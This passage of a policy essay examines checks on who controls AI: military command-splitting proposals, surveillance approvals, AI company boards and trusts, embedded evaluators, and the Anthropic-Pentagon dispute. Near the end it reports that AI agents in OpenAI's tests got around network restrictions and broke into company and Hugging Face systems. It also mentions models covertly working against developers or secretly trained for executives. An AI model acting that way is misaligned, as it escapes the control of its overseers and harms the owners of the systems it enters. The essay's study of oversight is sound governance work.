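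The American court that approves intelligence surveillance refused 11 of roughly 34,000 applications from 1979 to 2012, but a refusal rate can understate how closely judges review applications. When the court's presiding judge counted more carefully for three months in 2013, 24.4 percent of matters had changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions, so the judges were evidently not approving whatever they received. But between 2016 and 2017, four of the court's judges approved successive applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. Although the judges were independent of the FBI, they all relied on its account of the facts.

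British commissioners have had the same difficulty. In 2019 Adrian Fulford, then the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, found that the security service MI5 had handled intercepted data unlawfully, although it had assured the commissioners that its safeguards were sound. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that, as a result, ministers had issued some warrants unlawfully. Inspection exposed a problem that reviews of individual applications had missed.

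A government could learn more by publishing how many applications officials withdrew or changed after a judge's questions, as well as how many the judges refused. Inspectors could compare a random sample of approved warrants with the agency's original files. Planting applications with known flaws would show how many flaws the commissioners miss.

### Splitting command over military AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want no single person to control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Their Forethought report outlines two ways to arrange this. In the first, junior officers each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general can use a large force only by going through them. In the second, a large force can act as one unit, but several people must approve its orders. Larger changes in strategy could require more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

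These two designs fail differently. Suppose 100 officers each control 1 percent of a country's autonomous weapons. Even if 90 refuse to join a coup, the ten who obey may be enough for it to succeed, unless some of the others use their own weapons to stop them. Under the second design, a single refusal can hold back the entire force if every approver must agree, but a leader who secures all the approvers gets the entire force at once. It seems safer to combine the two, with separate officers controlling small groups of weapons and joint approval required for any operation that uses many groups.

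The proposal calls for "multiple high-ranking officials" but doesn't specify who appoints them, who can dismiss them or what they must see before they decide. It also doesn't specify whether one refusal is final, or whether a leader can replace the person who refused. In most countries all high-ranking officers answer to the same head of state, so the approvers would be in the same position as the officers at Findlay's court-martial, who all ranked below the general who brought the charges.

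These gaps are understandable, since the proposal is a preliminary list of rules and its authors stress their uncertainty about the details, but the protection it offers depends on those details. With the earlier illustrative values, five officers under one principal stop an abusive order with probability 0.33. Adding a sixth officer under the same principal raises this to 0.35. Adding a judge with a separate principal instead raises it to 0.41, even if the judge is no more likely to refuse than anyone else. The optional judicial veto may therefore be the most valuable part of the design.

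Forethought also suggests two safeguards that depend less on the approvers. Autonomous weapons could have a remote off-switch that does not rely on the AI's judgment, though somebody would have to decide who holds it. The report more tentatively proposes that these weapons never fire on a country's own citizens, so that a government facing an uprising would have to rely on human soldiers, who can refuse.

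The United States is moving toward more central control of its drones. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a plan to put the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate.

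The Pentagon hopes a single headquarters will get cheap drones to troops faster. The new command's approved mission is largely to build and sustain these drones, so other commanders may still direct them in combat. But if one headquarters came to control the software for every service's drones, a leader who controlled that headquarters could weaken the safeguards on all of them at once. Having separate commanders would give little protection if a shared software update could give someone else control of their drones.

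### Is independent approval too slow?

Military leaders often object that approval takes time they do not have. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who was responsible for defending North America, told senators that people should supervise many automated decisions instead of making each one. DiNapoli quotes his warning about failing to operate "at the speed of relevance". In October 2026 a spokesperson for the American task force on drone defence said the task force would not tolerate slow bureaucracy while threats move quickly (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

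They are clearly right about some decisions. If a ship first detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in 100 seconds. Ten officials in different cities can't read a file and sign in that time. The officials also can't send approval to an aircraft that has lost contact with its base.

Even one person may add little when decisions are very quick. ARI, an American AI policy group, argues that short decision times and trust in the machine turn supervision into rubber-stamping. It wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds may let an operator notice an obvious mistake, but it isn't enough time to question whether an order is lawful.

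The objection applies to fewer decisions than it first appears to. An officer may have seconds to shoot down a particular drone, but a government has weeks to decide what kinds of target its systems may attack and where. A leader who wants to arrest the opposition or occupy parliament is rarely responding to an attack that will arrive in 100 seconds. Some of the delay that Pentagon leaders complain about is in purchasing. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November memo was aimed at the lengthy process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

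A panel can approve genuinely urgent decisions in advance, so that no time is lost when the attack comes. It could permit a system to shoot down unmanned aircraft within 20 kilometres of a named base for the next 30 days. The Pentagon's directive already requires autonomous weapons to stay within the time and area their commanders intended or, if they cannot, to stop or ask an operator. But permissions can grow or never end. In September 2001 Congress authorised force against those responsible for that month's attacks, with one member voting against. Presidents relied on that law for more than two decades, including against Islamic State, which emerged years later. A permission should therefore expire unless the panel renews it, and cover only the targets it names.

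Limits on scale restrict how much one person can do before others have to agree. A captain might be free to use 20 drones for an hour, but need approval from outside the captain's chain of command to use more. Such a limit contains the damage even if the captain is disloyal or the approvers are corrupt. But if an enemy attacked with 500 drones, the limit would restrict the captain when help was most needed. A higher limit for purely defensive weapons would reduce this problem. In cyber operations, the limit should be on the number of people affected, because a single command could black out a city.

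Rapid review afterwards also avoids delay. Britain lets a minister issue an urgent warrant without a judge's prior approval, but a commissioner must approve or refuse it within three working days. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected. This suits reversible actions, such as freezing an account. It can't undo a killing by a drone, and a leader who has already seized power may ignore the reviewers. Review works better if the action ends automatically unless the reviewers confirm it, since the leader then gains nothing by stalling them.

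A government can combine all three. Suppose a cyberattack hits hospital networks at three in the morning. The AI system immediately disconnects infected computers under a permission the panel gave months earlier, which also lets it block up to 1,000 outside addresses for 24 hours. Attacking the hackers' servers abroad needs approval from two officials who answer to different institutions. The next day a judge reads the logs, and the blocks end unless the judge extends them. The hospitals lose no time waiting for approval, and an official who misuses the system to block an opposition party's website can keep it blocked for only a day.

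### The five arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Who must agree | Who appoints and can dismiss them | What they see | Is one refusal final? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear launch | The president decides; two crews of two officers carry out the order | The military assigns and removes crews under the president's command | A coded order without reasons | No, other crews can launch and the president can replace commanders |
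| Pentagon review under Directive 3000.09 | Three senior officials, before development and again before fielding | The president appoints them with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them | Evidence about the weapon, but not later orders to use it | No, the deputy secretary can waive the review |
| Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act | At least two trained people | The police force or company that uses the system | The match, but not necessarily the reason for the search | No, the text does not forbid asking someone else |
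| British double lock | A minister and a judicial commissioner | The prime minister can dismiss the minister alone, but normally needs both Houses of Parliament to remove a commissioner | The application and any further information the commissioner demands | The minister's is; the head commissioner can overrule another commissioner's |
| Forethought's distributed command | Officers who each control part of the force, or several officials and possibly a court | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

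## Boards, outside auditors and suppliers as checks on those who control AI

Officials who approve a government's AI operations may rely on a model that a private company trained. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and at each company a few people decide what the model learns, whose instructions take priority and when the model changes.

If every member of an approval panel consults one company's model, that company's leaders can influence them all at once. The leaders can't dismiss anyone on the panel, so they are not its common principal in the strict sense. Inside the company, the chief executive is a common principal in that sense, because he or she can hire, promote or dismiss the engineers and safety researchers who might notice a biased update or refuse to make it. The board of directors is supposed to check the chief executive.

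### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. It later set up a business to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control, and investors had no say in who sat on it. Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The outsiders held no shares in the business and did not work for Altman, who had no power to remove them. Formally, they were far more independent of him than most officials are of a president.

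Employees and investors could not overrule the directors, but they could leave. On Monday Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest, and to anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board with two new members, and the other three directors who had dismissed Altman left.

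The directors had given staff hardly any explanation, which made the dismissal look reckless. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Employees probably revolted both to check a board they thought rash and to protect their shares. The directors' legal power was of little use once almost nobody would work under their decision.

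AI may weaken employees' influence in such disputes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. When a company needs fewer employees, a walkout is less of a threat to its board, but also to a chief executive whom the employees want to restrain. The outcome of a similar dispute might depend on who controlled the passwords to the company's AI systems.

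### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent. The Foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. Its safety and security committee can halt the release of a model.

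At the time of the reorganisation, nearly all the corporation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the Foundation's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee, sat only on the Foundation's board. The two attorneys general are a more independent check, because voters elect them and they can sue to enforce the nonprofit's purpose. But lawsuits are slow, and the attorneys general know only what the company reports or what they can compel it to disclose.

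Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees hold no shares in the company, but a special class of stock lets them elect and remove some directors, a number that grows in stages to a majority of the board. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees choose their successors for one-year terms after consulting the company. As with Pakistan's judges, choosing their own successors makes the trustees hard for outsiders to capture but also hard to correct.

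The trustees can't halt a training run themselves. They have to elect directors who will, and those directors could face the same threats from staff and investors that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, and said the required majority would rise as the trustees' powers grew, but gave no figures in its announcement.

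The pressure on both companies' overseers has grown with the money involved. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in eleven months, and reports that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. A public listing might spread the shares among so many owners that a supermajority against the trust becomes hard to assemble, but it could also bring in owners with more reason to oppose the trust.

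### Evaluators with an employee's access

Directors and trustees learn most of what they know about a company from the managers they oversee. In September 2026 Amodei promised that outside "embedded evaluators" would work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI. Access to training records matters because a model's stated reasoning is an unreliable guide to what it is doing.

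Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although it said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to sell services based on Claude, Anthropic's model, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it.

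METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, is less dependent on AI companies. Through 2025 it took no payment from them for its evaluations, though it accepted free access to their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees began working inside Anthropic in October 2026. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

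Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The ties have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* called that report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Gyges's point that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority is harder to answer.

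OpenAI's version is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, with limits on what they may see, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised.

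Apollo's terms for assessing OpenAI leave it some freedom to publish criticism. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers can at least learn that something is missing. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

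None of this work is aimed mainly at people who misuse a company's power. Apollo, for instance, looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions, but a model that executives had secretly trained to favour them would be doing what its developers intended. To find such a model, evaluators would have to compare its behaviour with the company's published rules and ask who approved each change to its training.

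### Auditors by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed an accord that includes independent audits. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. If he chooses its members and can dismiss them, all ten will answer to the same person.

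In December the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

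The commitments are also voluntary. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its message to the companies as "police yourselves". Each company hires its own auditor, much as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment that made their auditors more honest.

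Copying that experiment would be difficult because few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its methods miss a kind of deception at one company, they will probably also miss it at the other. A lottery among three or four evaluators would still take the choice away from the companies, but it would add little variety.

Some of these checks may become legal requirements. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes secure access for auditors as becoming a legal obligation, and reports that the governor of Illinois has signed SB 315, which the auditing organisation AVERI endorsed. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes federal legislation on auditing and embedded evaluators. A statute could stop a company from ending the arrangement when it dislikes the results, but only if someone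 other than the company chose and paid the evaluators.

### Who can say no?

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to use it. The paper asks who inside a company can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. It accepts an answer only if it contains:

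- a named person who owns the decision;
- the date when the arrangement takes effect;
- a number that others can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has.

The White House commitments have dates but don't meet the other three requirements. OpenAI's safety committee does better because it has a known chair and the formal power to halt a release. To pass, OpenAI would also have to publish how often the committee has changed a decision about a release and whether anyone has tested its power to halt one.

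| Who checks the company | Who chooses them | Who can end their role | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety and security committee | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board | The release of a model |
| Anthropic's trustees | Existing trustees, after consulting the company | Fellow trustees, when a one-year term ends; a shareholder supermajority can change the trust | Nothing directly, but they can replace the directors they elect |
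| METR and Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Nothing announced |
| The four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, by not continuing after the pilot | Nothing announced |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company | Each company | Nothing announced |

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the comparison leaves out what makes those supervisors effective: the bank does not decide whether to pay them, and they can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator who can only publish resembles an auditor, whose report may arrive after the training run has ended.

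Even evaluators with full access can miss a problem if they look at the wrong time. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A six-week evaluation could have begun and ended between those two events.

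The paper therefore proposes a supervisor inside each company. The supervisors' pay would come from a fund that all the companies contribute to and an independent body manages, so no company could cut off its own supervisor's pay. The supervisor could stop any action on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. Companies could create this power by contract before any law did, as New York's banks once agreed to let their own clearing house examine and expel them.

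Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad, and that supervisors with strong powers may not use them. Switzerland's regulator, for example, had worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies keeping more records of those decisions. Even so, their simplest test, which is to check who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension, is easy to apply and exposes the main weakness of the 2026 arrangements.

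### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also check the state by refusing to let a government use its model for certain purposes. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, insisted that suppliers allow every lawful use, and Anthropic refused to drop its two limits.

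On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to spy on or sabotage American systems.

Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without human involvement. It also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can assemble a detailed picture of anyone's life from data the government may legally buy. In *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, Getto (2026) agrees with Anthropic on weapons and warns that people who must approve a thousand targets a day are only rubber-stamping them.

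The government replied that it had no intention of conducting illegal surveillance, and that Congress and the courts, not a supplier, should decide what the military may do. Its strongest argument was that a company that can change or restrict its model might do so during an operation, when soldiers already depend on it. Commanders could not be sure that a lawful order would be carried out if an executive at the company disapproved.

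In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both rulings. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Trump had by then said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, but doubts that the calm will last.

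Judged by the same standards as an official, Anthropic was willing to refuse but poorly protected, and the government punished it for refusing. The government also had other suppliers and needed only one to agree, just as it needs only one willing official when each can sign alone. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that allowed all lawful uses, although OpenAI said it kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

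### Does a private veto disperse power?

A supplier's refusal adds a check if the government must then persuade someone it does not control. But it also gives unelected executives a say over national policy. In 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend his company's Starlink satellite internet to the area around Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk refused, saying that agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. He may have been right about the danger, but one businessman decided whether an ally's operation could go ahead.

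How well a supplier's power to refuse disperses control depends on what else the supplier can do. A company that publishes its limits before the sale, applies them to every customer and can only withhold its own product has a narrow veto. The government can read the terms, choose another supplier or ask Congress to change the law. A company whose chief executive decides case by case, or that can secretly alter a model the army already uses, has something closer to command. If its model is also far better than any other, the company could influence decisions unrelated to AI by threatening to withdraw it.

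A contract can remove some of this power. The government could run a fixed version of the model on its own computers, with the agreed limits built in, and neither side could change it without the other's signature. Soldiers would not have to fear a sudden shutdown, and the company could not secretly make the model loyal to itself. But the company could no longer see how the government was using the model, so it might not learn that an agency was breaking the terms. An inspector who had access to the logs and whom neither side could dismiss would have to check instead.

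Someone other than the supplier or the president also needs to settle disputes about a limit. The contract could let either side take a disputed use to a judge with the necessary security clearance. That use would pause for up to 48 hours while the judge decided, except for defence against an attack already under way. A company that objected to a list of people to arrest could then delay the arrests and put its evidence before a court, but it could not make national policy alone. This would work only if the government could not punish the company for going to the judge, and the appeals court's ruling leaves that protection in doubt.
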